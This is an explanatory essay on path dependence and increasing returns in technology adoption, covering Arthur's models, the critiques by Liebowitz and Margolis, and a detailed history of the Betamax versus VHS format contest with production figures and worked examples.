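# Path dependence and tipping points in technology competition: Betamax, VHS and positive feedback in adoption

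## How a technology's early users attract later ones

Many technologies become more valuable to each new user as more people use them. Economists call this property increasing returns to adoption. It produces positive feedback, in which a gain in market share makes further gains more likely. When two such technologies compete for the same job, a small early lead can therefore grow until one of them has nearly the whole market. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard, railway track gauge, personal computer operating systems, and the home videocassette recorder, where VHS defeated Betamax in the 1980s. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the economic historian Paul David, both then at Stanford University, contributed most to the modern theory, which also dates from the 1980s.

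*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an imaginary island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no inherent preference, so their choices are fairly random at first. But each driver does better on the side that most others use, and this advantage rises steeply with that side's share of drivers. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers all soon choose it too.

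Arthur draws four properties of choice under increasing returns from this example and the model that follows it. The outcome may be inefficient, since nothing in the process ensures that the better side wins. It is rigid, in that a modest payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to face the oncoming traffic. It is unpredictable, even for an observer who knows every driver's preferences and options. And it depends on small early events, such as a dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light. Arthur defines these "historical small events" as events or conditions outside the observer's knowledge, which need not be random in any deeper sense. The island example also shows that historians would be wrong to conclude that one side was superior because everyone came to use it.

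Suppose that a driver's payoff on each side of the road equals the share of drivers who use it. If a share *p* keeps to the right, the payoff is *p* on the right and 1 − *p* on the left, so the right is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. One half is then the critical mass, the share above which adoption sustains itself. Tipping is the move from shared use towards dominance by one side. Now suppose the government pays a bonus of 0.2 to anyone who drives on the left. The critical mass for the right rises to 60 per cent, because *p* must now exceed 1.2 − *p*. The bonus may well decide the outcome while the two sides are still close, but it has no effect once everyone drives on the right, since a lone driver on the left would get 0.2 instead of 1.

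In that last state, called lock-in, adopters keep choosing one technology even if payoffs change slightly. Arthur saw that this makes it hard for governments to keep two such technologies in use, such as road and rail freight. A small subsidy will not revive the one that has fallen behind, and a large one will shift the whole market to it and drive out the other.

Textbook economics mostly concerns the opposite case, diminishing returns. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) uses the example of coffee plantations. A planter who keeps expanding must eventually use land less suited to coffee, and costs rise. Every plantation reaches this limit, so many of them share the market, at a price determined by people's taste for coffee and the supply of good land. Diminishing returns can also lead competing technologies to share a market. According to *Increasing Returns*,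 Arthur's short summary of the theory, hydropower and petroleum share Norway's energy market because the country has a limited number of good dam sites. A producer's lucky early lead fades as its costs rise. Economists call such a process ergodic, a term from probability theory meaning that early accidents don't change the long-run outcome.

Markets can also stay divided because users differ. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle many, so manufacturers chose based on which cotton they could get.

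Increasing returns have long caused trouble for economic theory. Arrow (1994), in his foreword to Arthur's book *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, finds them in the opening chapters of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* and compares the later tradition to an underground river that surfaces every few decades. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) is part of that tradition. Marshall remarked that where firms have falling costs, the market goes to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Arthur reads this as an early statement of the problem that any of the firms could win and the theory cannot be used to predict which.

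Marshall used the phrase more reluctantly. It appears in a footnote, as an unwelcome conclusion that followed from the premises of the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, and Marshall thought that real firms usually escaped it. He argued that able manufacturers lose their energy in time, and their businesses decline while the industry keeps growing. That may be a fair account of a Victorian family firm, but it is less useful for explaining a track gauge or a tape format, which doesn't depend on a founder's energy.

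### Where increasing returns come from

The sources of increasing returns differ in who gains from a new adopter and how soon. One source is learning by using, in which engineers improve later versions of a technology by studying the faults that appear in use. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had been flown for some time. Only later buyers benefit from these improvements, because early buyers still have the old model. The gains from learning can also level off, and if this happens for both competing technologies, both may survive.

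Economies of scale lower a technology's average cost as more people use it. Arthur reports that the first disk of Microsoft's Windows operating system cost $50 million to produce and each further disk $3. The average cost is therefore about $53 at one million copies and about $8 at ten million, so the firm with more customers can charge less and still profit. Freight carriers likewise spread their fixed costs over more traffic. If road and rail start with similar costs, timely lobbying or a new industrial region may bring extra traffic to one of them. Its cost per ton-mile then falls, more shippers switch to it, and its cost falls again.

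Falling costs alone do not prove that this mechanism is at work. The economist Stephen Margolis, who with Stan Liebowitz became a leading critic of the theory, argues that the long decline in the cost of many new technologies results more from rapid technical progress than from scale. If every producer's costs fall at the same pace regardless of sales, the larger producer gains no advantage.

Network effects arise on the buyers' side, when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In direct network effects, the value comes from the other users themselves. A telephone is useless to its only owner, and each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call. Unlike learning by using, network effects also benefit those who joined early. The product's value to the next buyer depends on its installed base, the number of units already in use.

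In the indirect form, the value comes through complementary goods, such as software for a computer or films for a videocassette recorder. Publishers release more titles for the machine with the most buyers, and those titles attract more buyers. Around 1980, the operating systems competing for the personal computer included CP/M, which came first, and Microsoft's DOS, which ran on the IBM PC. In Arthur's account, the growing number of DOS users led software firms such as Lotus to write for DOS, and their programs brought in more users, although computer professionals derided the system. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* points out that a product can reach a very large market share this way without misconduct by its maker.

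A product may dominate a market because it is cheaper or better, so a large share is not in itself evidence of network effects. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* therefore measures tipping more narrowly, as the difference between a market's expected concentration and the concentration a model predicts for the same market without indirect network effects.

Another source is technical interrelatedness, the need for the parts of a system to fit one another. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates it with railways. The most common track gauge in the world, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a primitive coal tramway near Newcastle on which the engineer George Stephenson had worked. The gauge has outlasted the original track and rolling stock because track and wheels wear out at different times, and the railway must replace whichever wears out first with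 something that fits the other. The gauge also spread because a new line gains by matching the lines it connects to, which is a network effect among railway companies.

Skills can keep users with a technology just as equipment can. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus aircraft only has to update that training for the next Airbus, but would have to retrain them from scratch for another make. Economists call the expense of such a change a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer discuss switching costs alongside network effects in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* because both can tie customers to early choices. A switching cost ties buyers to their own earlier choices, while a network effect ties them to what other people chose.

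Expectations can start the feedback before a technology has many users. Buyers care how many people will use a standard in future, so they try to guess which one will prevail. If enough of them guess the same one, it will prevail, though Arthur notes that the guess may have very little basis. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that even rational expectations about later adopters' choices can make lock-in more likely.

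Firms can also try to influence expectations. Unlike either side of the road in Arthur's island example, a technology may have a sponsor, a firm that owns it and can price, license and promote it. Sponsors who foresee lock-in have reason to compete for early customers with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer argue that this early competition can be even fiercer than ordinary competition between compatible products.

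### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on tastes, costs and technology. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives a stricter definition for random processes, which are path dependent if the probabilities of their long-run outcomes change as a consequence of their own history. Chance events along the way can change the outcome of such a process. David rejects the popular comparison with chaos theory, in which a butterfly's wings cause a distant hurricane, because chaos is a property of deterministic systems, where the starting point fixes everything that follows.

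An outcome can depend on history and be hard to reverse without being worse than it could have been. Writers on the subject often infer the second of these claims from the first, and the third from the second. Some early clocks, including the one Paolo Uccello decorated in Florence cathedral in the fifteenth century, had hands that turned anticlockwise. According to Arthur, that convention had disappeared after about 1550. Accident may well have decided the direction, and reversing it now would be very inconvenient, but nobody is worse off for reading clocks clockwise.

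A technology that suits every adopter best at every level of use will win and stay dominant regardless of the order of events, so lasting dominance can also arise without historical accident.

Adopters can settle on a technology that is worse in the long run even when chance plays no part. Arthur considers identical adopters who choose between one technology that is better at the start and another that would be better once many people used it. Each adopter takes the first, because the second has no users yet and offers a lower payoff. The order in which they arrive makes no difference, and an observer could predict the result with certainty. The earliest adopters do better this way, but later ones get less than they would have if everyone had taken the second technology, and once enough people have adopted, the total payoff is lower too. The loss here occurs because each adopter considers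 only present payoffs and no one has the means or motive to coordinate their choices.

The most heated part of the debate is over how much such losses matter. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that an outcome counts as a market failure only if the inefficiency is remediable, meaning that people knew of a better feasible alternative, or could have known of one, when they chose. By that test, a railway builder who picked a poor gauge in 1830 and could not have foreseen later traffic made no economic error, however costly the gauge proved. David replies that the test is too strict. If a better early decision would have spared people the expense of switching from a poor standard, that expense is part of the loss, even where switching is no longer worthwhile. David's point seems right as accounting, but it makes inefficiency much harder to prove than the other two claims, because it requires an estimate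 of how a technology that hardly anyone used would have developed if everyone had used it.

Researchers give three rival explanations for why one technology wins. Arthur argues that small early events decide the outcome, because feedback enlarges whatever lead they happen to create. Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who studied the videotape contest in detail, give more weight to firms' strategies, because choices of partners, production capacity and product design create the lead that feedback then enlarges. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the product's merits usually decide the outcome, because buyers can recognise what suits them and the owners of a better technology can profit by winning them over.

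## The contest between Betamax and VHS, 1974 to 1988

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975. The Victor Company of Japan, known as JVC, followed about eighteen months later with an incompatible format, VHS. Beta recorders, made by Sony and the firms that adopted its format, made up most of the world's output until the end of 1977. VHS moved ahead in 1978, and by 1988 only about one new machine in 300 was a Beta model.

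Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, reconstruct these years from Japanese business histories, the trade weekly *TV Digest* and interviews with managers at Sony, JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, tell much the same story but explain the result differently. Both accounts draw on James Lardner's book *Fast Forward* (1987), so where they agree on an event, they may both be relying on Lardner.

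### A shared ancestor

In 1956 Ampex, a small Californian firm, invented a video recorder that cost more than $50,000 and sold almost entirely to television stations. Sony, JVC and Matsushita spent the 1960s making recorders smaller and cheaper. In 1971 Sony brought out the U-Matic, which held three-quarter-inch tape in a closed cassette instead of on open reels. It was still too bulky and expensive for most homes, but schools and other institutions bought it.

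The three Japanese firms had agreed in 1970 to adopt the U-Matic as their standard for institutional machines. They also signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' video-recording patents. Matsushita, whose brands included Panasonic and National, was by far the largest of the three. It owned most of JVC, but JVC developed its own products.

Betamax and VHS both descended from the U-Matic and closely resembled each other. Both used half-inch tape and a spinning drum whose heads recorded the picture as a series of slanting tracks. Both also used azimuth recording, in which two heads set at different angles record alternate tracks. Each head picks up little signal from the other's tracks, so the tracks need no blank space between them and a metre of tape can hold more. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony gave JVC and Matsushita technical details of its advance in azimuth recording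 while trying to persuade them to adopt Betamax. The cross-licence probably left Sony few ways to use its patents to block a similar machine.

The U-Matic agreement also made Sony wary of compromise. In 1970 Sony had a smaller machine with azimuth recording nearly ready, which might have appealed to households. Matsushita and JVC could not yet mass-produce it, so the three firms settled for the wide tape and large cassette. Sony's managers came to see that concession as a mistake.

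### Sony's search for partners

By 1974 six incompatible designs for home recorders were on sale or close to completion. They came from Sony, JVC, Matsushita, RCA in the United States, Philips in the Netherlands, and a partnership of Sanyo and Toshiba. Sony understood that it could not establish a world standard alone. In September it asked Matsushita and JVC to adopt its new recorder jointly and showed a prototype to RCA.

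Sony spoke of joint development, but it had largely finished the design and had already begun tooling up its factory, so any change a partner wanted would be expensive. NYU Stern's *Betamax and VHS* (2002), a business-school case study, adds that Matsushita's founder, Konosuke Matsushita, was unhappy that Sony had not consulted him about the design.

The Betamax could record for only one hour. RCA had lent or given 200 experimental recorders to American customers earlier that year and had concluded that a successful machine needed to record for at least two hours. RCA was impressed enough by the Betamax to abandon its own design, but it declined to adopt Sony's. Matsushita also questioned the one-hour limit when it saw the prototype in December. JVC had been designing VHS to record for two hours from the start, and these reactions made it more determined to continue.

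Sony eventually decided to modify the Betamax for two-hour recording and put off further licensing talks until it had done so. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused, saying that the machine was not yet perfected. Cusumano and colleagues suggest two further reasons: Sony still hoped to win over Matsushita, a far more valuable partner, and Hitachi, which had little experience with video recorders, wanted Sony to build the machines for it at first. Under this arrangement, known as original equipment manufacturer (OEM) supply, one company makes a product that another sells under its own brand. Sony had always avoided OEM supply, and its chairman, Akio Morita, declared in early 1976 that "Sony is not an OEM manufacturer".

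JVC told Matsushita about VHS in April 1975, the month in which Sony introduced the Betamax, and by September it had a prototype to demonstrate. Hitachi joined in December. JVC asked Sharp and Mitsubishi Electric to join in January 1976, and both had agreed by the autumn, partly because Hitachi persuaded them. JVC promised finished machines to Hitachi although it could then make only 2,000 to 3,000 a month, while Sony could make more than 7,000. It also invited its partners to help refine the format.

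Matsushita was slower to commit, even though it owned most of JVC. It had launched its own recorder, the VX, in September 1975 and brought out an improved version the following May. Sony kept seeking its support. In the spring of 1976 the three firms met to play the same children's programme on a Betamax, a VHS and a VX machine. One Sony representative called the VHS recorder a copy of Betamax. The most important difference was cassette size. Sony had used the efficient recording method to make its cassette as small as a paperback, whereas JVC had used a larger one to fit two hours of recording.

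Between June and August 1976, Sony and JVC each asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to back its format. MITI favoured Sony, which already had a machine on the market, and proposed that JVC adopt the Betamax. It also suggested that the two firms negotiate a single standard, which could be either format or a combination of them. The firms accepted neither proposal.

JVC announced its first VHS recorder on 9 September 1976, according to Invention & Technology's *Development of VHS, a World Standard for Home Video Recording*. Science Museum Group's *JVC HR-3300 VHS Video Recorder* gives 31 October as the date it went on sale in Japan. It cost 256,000 yen. Sony introduced a new one-hour Betamax the same month for 215,000 yen, so early VHS buyers paid more for a longer recording time. By then Sony had sold more than 100,000 machines.

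Matsushita publicly adopted VHS in January 1977, after at least fourteen months of studying how to manufacture it. In February Sanyo and Toshiba, whose own recorder had sold poorly, joined the Beta camp. So did Zenith, the leading American brand of colour television.

Shops sold video recorders alongside televisions, so Cusumano and colleagues use each camp's share of colour-television sales in 1976 as a rough measure of its selling power. Among the world's ten largest consumer electronics companies, the Beta firms had 25.8 per cent of world sales and the VHS firms had 26.6 per cent. VHS had a larger lead in individual countries because it attracted more of the other brands. Its supporters had nearly 60 per cent of the market in Japan, against 37 per cent for Beta's, and 49 per cent in the United States, against 41 per cent.

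### Recording a football game

RCA helped give VHS that American lead, but it had no recorder to sell at the start of 1977. Late in 1976 JVC had offered to supply RCA, which refused because JVC could not make enough machines. Matsushita had the capacity, and in February 1977 RCA asked it for a recorder that could tape an American football game, which meant at least three hours. At the time, VHS could record for two hours, as could the new Betamax that Sony was about to release.

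A tape's playing time is its length divided by its speed. The first Betamax moved its tape at 4 centimetres per second, so an hour's recording took 144 metres. Sony reached two hours with the same cassette by halving the speed and recording tracks half as wide, which somewhat reduced picture quality. The VHS cassette held about 247 metres, which lasted slightly over two hours at 3.3 centimetres per second. Matsushita applied Sony's method to this longer tape and got four hours.

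Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the four-hour recorder and finished it in two months, or six weeks in Liebowitz and Margolis's account. By the end of March it had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 of the machines before the end of the year, equal to roughly 15 per cent of all VHS machines made in 1977. JVC's staff took no part in the project, objecting that the slower speed spoiled the picture. JVC did not sell a four-hour machine under its own brand until the summer of 1979.

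RCA's recorder reached American shops in the summer of 1977. Its advertisements gave little more than the playing time and the $1,000 price. Zenith cut the price of its Beta machine to $996. Liebowitz and Margolis cite these moves as evidence that the two sides matched each other closely, but Cusumano and colleagues find that Sony and Zenith took more than two months to respond. Zenith was also paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita, and it demanded new terms.

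Four other American brands, General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes, chose VHS that year because they thought the format RCA supported would probably win in the American market. The retailer Sears, which bought its machines from Sanyo, chose Beta, as did the Japanese firms Pioneer, Aiwa and NEC.

The two camps continued to extend their playing times. These are the dates that Cusumano and colleagues give for the longest recordings available from each maker:

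| Date | Beta | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | 1 hour (Sony) | |
| October 1976 | | 2 hours (JVC) |
| March 1977 | 2 hours (Sony) | |
| October 1977 | | 4 hours (Matsushita) |
| October 1978 | 3 hours (Sony) | |
| March 1979 | 4.5 hours (Sony) | |
| August 1979 | | 6 hours (Matsushita), 4 hours (JVC) |
| December 1979 | | 6 hours (JVC) |
| September 1982 | 5 hours (Sony) | |

The October 1977 date is probably a few months late, because the same paper lists a Matsushita model with four-hour recording in June, and RCA was selling its version that summer. The paper also lists an eight-hour Sony machine in March 1982, six months before Sony's five-hour one. This looks like a mistake, because Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the eight hours to VHS and put Beta's maximum at five.

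Sony matched JVC's original two-hour playing time within five months, but took about a year and a half to match Matsushita's four hours. Its first two-hour model was not compatible with the one-hour Betamax. Some of Beta's later gains in playing time came from thinner tape rather than new machines. How much buyers cared about playing time compared with picture quality is still disputed.

Sony was usually first with other features, but its rivals soon matched it. It introduced a wireless remote control in March 1977, and Matsushita had one by June. Matsushita and JVC were first with stereo recording, in August 1979, and Sony followed eleven months later.

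### How many machines each camp made

The following production figures are in thousands of machines. Cusumano and colleagues compiled them mostly from the Japanese business press, but those for 1985 to 1988 come from JVC's public relations department. This change of source may account for part of the sharp rise in VHS output in 1985 and the drop in 1986.

| Year | Beta output | VHS output | Beta share of output | Beta total to date | VHS total to date |
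|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% | 195 | 110 |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% | 619 | 449 |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% | 1,213 | 1,327 |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% | 2,064 | 2,663 |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% | 3,552 | 5,585 |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% | 6,572 | 12,063 |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% | 10,289 | 21,480 |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% | 14,861 | 35,125 |
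| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% | 20,903 | 58,589 |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% | 24,290 | 99,566 |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% | 25,396 | 129,119 |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 2% | 26,065 | 168,886 |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% | 26,213 | 213,647 |

Sony's head start was very small compared with the eventual market. By the end of 1977 the two camps had made about 1.07 million machines, less than 0.5 per cent of the roughly 240 million they would make by the end of 1988. Beta's year-end lead in total production never exceeded 170,000 machines. VHS eliminated that lead during 1978, when the industry made almost 1.5 million machines.

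World totals don't show the differences between countries. The Betamax reached the United States in February 1976, about a year and a half before RCA's recorder, and Sony had that market almost to itself in the meantime. Sony had hardly any head start in Europe, which took only 8 per cent of the roughly 400,000 recorders Japan exported in 1977.

Beta grew rapidly even as it lost share. Its output rose every year until 1984, when it was ten times its 1978 level, but VHS output grew almost 27-fold over the same period. Sony and its partners' Beta business expanded quickly for six years after VHS overtook it, and sales did not collapse until 1985.

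In 1978 the VHS camp could make more machines than the Beta camp, mainly because of Matsushita, which had more capacity than all the other Japanese producers combined. VHS makers could produce 126,000 machines a month: 100,000 at Matsushita, 20,000 at JVC and 6,000 at Hitachi. Beta makers could produce 65,000: 45,000 at Sony and 10,000 each at Toshiba and Sanyo.

Cusumano and colleagues attribute much of the VHS lead to this ability to deliver more machines. Their own figures for 1978 give some reason for caution, because the Beta camp had spare capacity over the year as a whole. At those monthly rates it could have made 780,000 recorders, but it made 594,000. The VHS camp used an even smaller share of its capacity, about 58 per cent. Shortages may still have affected particular firms or the busiest months.

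Sources differ on how far Beta had fallen by 1983. Liebowitz and Margolis put its world share at 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the production figures. Separate sales figures for six large markets support the higher number. In 1983 Beta had 25 per cent of sales in the United States, 30 per cent in Japan, 24 per cent in Britain and 20 per cent in each of West Germany, France and Italy, or about 25 per cent overall. A share of 12 per cent would fit better between 1984 and 1985.

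### Europe and Philips's third format

Philips was the largest consumer electronics firm in Europe, though it had less than a quarter of the region's colour-television sales. Philips and its German ally Grundig were making home recorders to a 1972 design. Most other European brands had also sold these machines, but all of them had stopped by 1975.

RCA had given up its own design after seeing the Japanese machines, but Philips decided to surpass them. It began work on a new recorder in 1975 and in the meantime extended the old one's recording time to two hours. The new format, V-2000, reached the market in 1980. It had impressive technical features but was complex and expensive to make. Philips's recorders sold for 20 to 30 per cent more than Beta and VHS machines, and the company had trouble making them reliable.

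JVC used those years to recruit the brands that Philips had left without a recorder. In 1977 JVC and its Japanese partners agreed on the specifications of a VHS machine for PAL, the colour-television system used in much of Europe. JVC then offered finished machines to Telefunken, Thomson, Thorn, Nordmende and others. Its small factory, which had discouraged RCA, mattered less in Europe because each firm needed fewer recorders. By 1978 almost every European brand outside the Philips camp had chosen VHS.

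The European market began to grow quickly soon afterwards. Europe's share of Japan's video-recorder exports rose from 8 per cent in 1977 to 52 per cent in 1982. Most European buyers got their first recorder when most local brands already supported VHS. V-2000 did best in West Germany and Italy, where it had 20 per cent of sales in 1983. It had 10 per cent in France and 2 per cent in Britain, and none in the United States or Japan.

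By 1983–84 about 40 companies sold VHS recorders, 12 sold Beta and 7 sold V-2000. NYU Stern counts Philips and Grundig among the VHS companies, but Cusumano and colleagues still list both under V-2000.

### Films on tape

People used video recorders to tape broadcasts to watch later, to make and watch home movies, and to play films and other programmes they had bought or rented. The choice of format made little difference to the first two uses, because shops sold blank cassettes for both kinds of machine and few households exchanged recordings. It mattered a great deal for bought or rented programmes, because a VHS owner could not play a Beta cassette.

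Few early owners cared about pre-recorded tapes. Three quarters of owners in the United States bought none in the late 1970s. Even in 1983, 40 per cent never used them, and only 8 per cent called them important. In 1980 and 1981, 5 to 10 per cent of households with a television in most advanced countries had a video recorder, and forecasters typically expected ownership to level off at 15 to 30 per cent late in the decade. With so few machines in use, film distributors had little reason to offer many titles in either format.

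RCA began promoting films early. In 1978 it formed an alliance with Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on cassette, and gave everyone who bought an RCA recorder two Magnetic Video tapes and a club membership. Most of Magnetic Video's growth then came from VHS, and it built enough capacity to copy 2.4 VHS tapes for each Beta tape. Matsushita helped by developing high-speed copying equipment. Sony made a similar alliance with Video Corporation of America in 1979, but that company also continued to promote VHS.

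By 1980, according to one estimate, VHS tapes brought in 70 to 90 per cent of American cassette dealers' revenue. VHS accounted for 61 per cent of the machines produced worldwide up to then. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since VHS may have been stronger in the United States than elsewhere, but its lead in the film trade already seems to have been at least as large as its lead in recorder sales.

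Renting became common first in Britain. Many British households already rented their television sets, and the rental companies added recorders and tapes. The largest of these companies, Thorn and Granada, had ties to JVC and Hitachi and so emphasised VHS. In 1983, 29 per cent of British households with a television had a recorder, compared with 12 per cent in Japan and 10 per cent in the United States. Granada also opened rental shops in the United States in 1980 that stocked only VHS.

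Recorders reached 30 per cent of American homes by 1985, about five years ahead of most forecasts. Sales and rentals of pre-recorded tapes doubled each year from 1982 to 1986, and by 1984 they were a billion-dollar business in the United States. Rental shops stocked the format that most of their customers owned. This indirect network effect strengthened VHS, but only late in the contest. VHS had overtaken Beta in 1978 and had 72 per cent of world output by 1982, before film rental became a mass business in the United States.

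### The end of Beta and the afterlife of both formats

Zenith switched from Beta to VHS in the spring of 1984 and began buying its recorders from JVC instead of Sony. Beta output peaked that year and fell by 44 per cent in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis write that every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984. Sanyo and Toshiba still made Beta recorders that year, amounting to 9 per cent of world output, so if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, some firms must have been making both formats, as Sanyo was. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

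According to *End of an era* (2015), Sony puts its total sales of Betamax recorders at more than 18 million and kept making them until 2002, although Cusumano and colleagues date the end of Beta production to the late 1980s. Sony continued to make cassettes for the remaining users, and Fortune (2015) reported that it would ship the last of them in March 2016. By then VHS had lost its market to DVDs, which were themselves giving way to streaming. Funai Electric, the last manufacturer of VHS recorders, announced that it would stop production at the end of July 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

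## The view that small early events decide which technology wins

In Arthur's theory, small early events decide contests like the one between Betamax and VHS because positive feedback enlarges their effects. He developed the theory in the 1983 working paper that opens with the island of drivers, published a revised version in the *Economic Journal* in 1989, and applied it to video recorders in a magazine essay in 1990.

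Economists could already work out which long-run outcomes were possible under increasing returns, but not which would occur. Arthur compared such a market to a pencil standing on its point, which may fall in any direction. He addressed the problem by including the small events in his model and following the adopters one at a time.

### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Each adopter keeps the old equipment until it fails and must then choose A or B immediately. There are two types of adopter, R and S, in equal numbers. An outside observer knows everything about the market except when each adopter's equipment will fail, so to the observer the next adopter is equally likely to be an R or an S. The order in which adopters choose therefore represents all the small events of history.

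Adopters get the following payoffs:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and aR, bR, aS and bS are the payoffs before anyone has adopted either. R-types initially prefer A, so aR is greater than bR, and S-types initially prefer B, so bS is greater than aS. How much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff is given by r and s, which are positive under increasing returns, negative under diminishing returns and zero under constant returns.

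Each adopter chooses the technology with the higher return at the time. An R-type chooses A as long as aR + r·nA is greater than bR + r·nB. Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. Under increasing returns, the condition becomes d > −(aR − bR)/r, so R-types choose A unless B leads by more than (aR − bR)/r. Similarly, S-types choose B unless A leads by more than (bS − aS)/s.

While the lead is between those two limits, each type follows its own taste. The next adopter is equally likely to be an R, who raises d by one, or an S, who lowers it by one. So d follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one pound on every toss of a fair coin.

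Suppose r and s are both 1. Before anyone has adopted, R-types get 10 from A and 5.5 from B, while S-types get 5.5 from A and 8 from B. S-types will switch to A once it leads by more than 2.5 adopters, which in practice means 3. R-types will switch to B once it leads by more than 4.5, which means 5.

If the first seven people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, they all follow their own tastes and A leads by five adopters to two. The next S-type would get 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 from A and 8 + 2 = 10 from B, and so chooses A. That increases A's lead to at least 4, so the following S-type has even more reason to choose A, and B never gains another adopter. The limits at 3 and −5 are absorbing barriers, because once the lead reaches either one, it can't return to the range between them.

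A wins if it gets three adopters ahead before it falls five behind. Each step is a fair bet, so the expected change in the lead is zero. If *p* is the probability that A wins, then 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* is 5/8. The average time to lock-in is the product of the two distances, or 15 adopters, but about half of all contests are over by the eleventh adopter and about one in twenty is still undecided after forty.

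The same calculation with the general limits gives

chance that A wins = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

In the example, this gives 4.5/7, or about 64 per cent, slightly more than the correct 62.5 per cent. The formula places the barriers at 2.5 and 4.5, although the lead can change only by whole adopters. The error becomes negligible when the barriers are far apart. If each earlier adoption added only 0.01 to the payoff, A would need a lead of about 250 and B a lead of about 450, and the contest would last more than 110,000 adopters on average.

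One person's timing is important only where feedback is strong compared with people's tastes. In the original example, A's chance of winning rises from 5/8 to 6/8 if the first adopter is an R and falls to 4/8 if it is an S. With the weaker feedback, one arrival changes that chance by only about 1/700, so a large change takes a long run of luck or an event that affects many adopters at once.

Tastes still affect the odds. A is more likely to win because R-types prefer A more strongly than S-types prefer B, which makes S-types easier to convert. A is also better for adopters as a group, since its starting payoff averages 7.75 across the two types and B's averages 6.75, but B still wins three times in eight.

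A technology's chance of winning rises quickly as its share of supporters grows. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the 1989 version, gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types. In the example, if 60 per cent of arrivals were R-types, A would win about 90 per cent of the time.

### Why other markets forget their early accidents

Suppose instead that each earlier adoption subtracts 1 from the payoff, perhaps because users compete for a scarce input. R-types prefer A until it is five ahead, and S-types prefer B until it is three ahead. At either limit, both types choose the technology that is behind, so the next adoption always reduces the lead, and the barriers reflect the random walk instead of absorbing it.

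The lead can never exceed five adopters for A or three for B, so the market approaches an even split as it grows, whatever order adopters arrive in. After 1,000 adoptions, A's market share can be at most 50.25 per cent.

Under constant returns there are no barriers, because R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B, whatever others have chosen. The lead may grow large, but it typically grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, so its effect on market share shrinks toward zero. After 10,000 adoptions, the standard deviation of A's share is half a percentage point.

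Arthur compares the three cases by four properties. The process is efficient if, at every stage, no adopted option gives either type of adopter a lower payoff than the options passed over. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoff, made at any stage, can still affect some later choices. It is predictable if an observer can make a series of forecasts in advance that converge on the actual market shares. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same shares.

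| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient | Necessarily flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Adoption is inflexible under constant returns simply because R-types prefer A by a fixed amount, and a tiny subsidy to B is too small to change their choice. Under diminishing returns, a small subsidy moves the barriers slightly, and because the lead keeps returning to them, some later adopters will choose differently. Under increasing returns, a small subsidy has no such effect after lock-in, because the lead only moves further from the barrier.

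"Not predictable" here means only that the observer cannot know in advance which technology will win. The observer does know that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate each one's chance of doing so. The two could share the market for ever if R and S arrivals kept balancing each other, for instance by strictly alternating, but the probability of this is zero.

### A better technology that never gets started

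In the random-walk model, R-types and S-types disagree about which technology is better. Arthur's 1989 article also gives figures for the case of identical adopters who all choose the technology that pays less in the long run. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces its figures:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
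| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, and chooses A. The second would get slightly more from A and still only 4 from B. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person can get 19 from A or 4 from B, which no one has adopted yet. If the first 90 had chosen B instead, that person would have received 31 from B.

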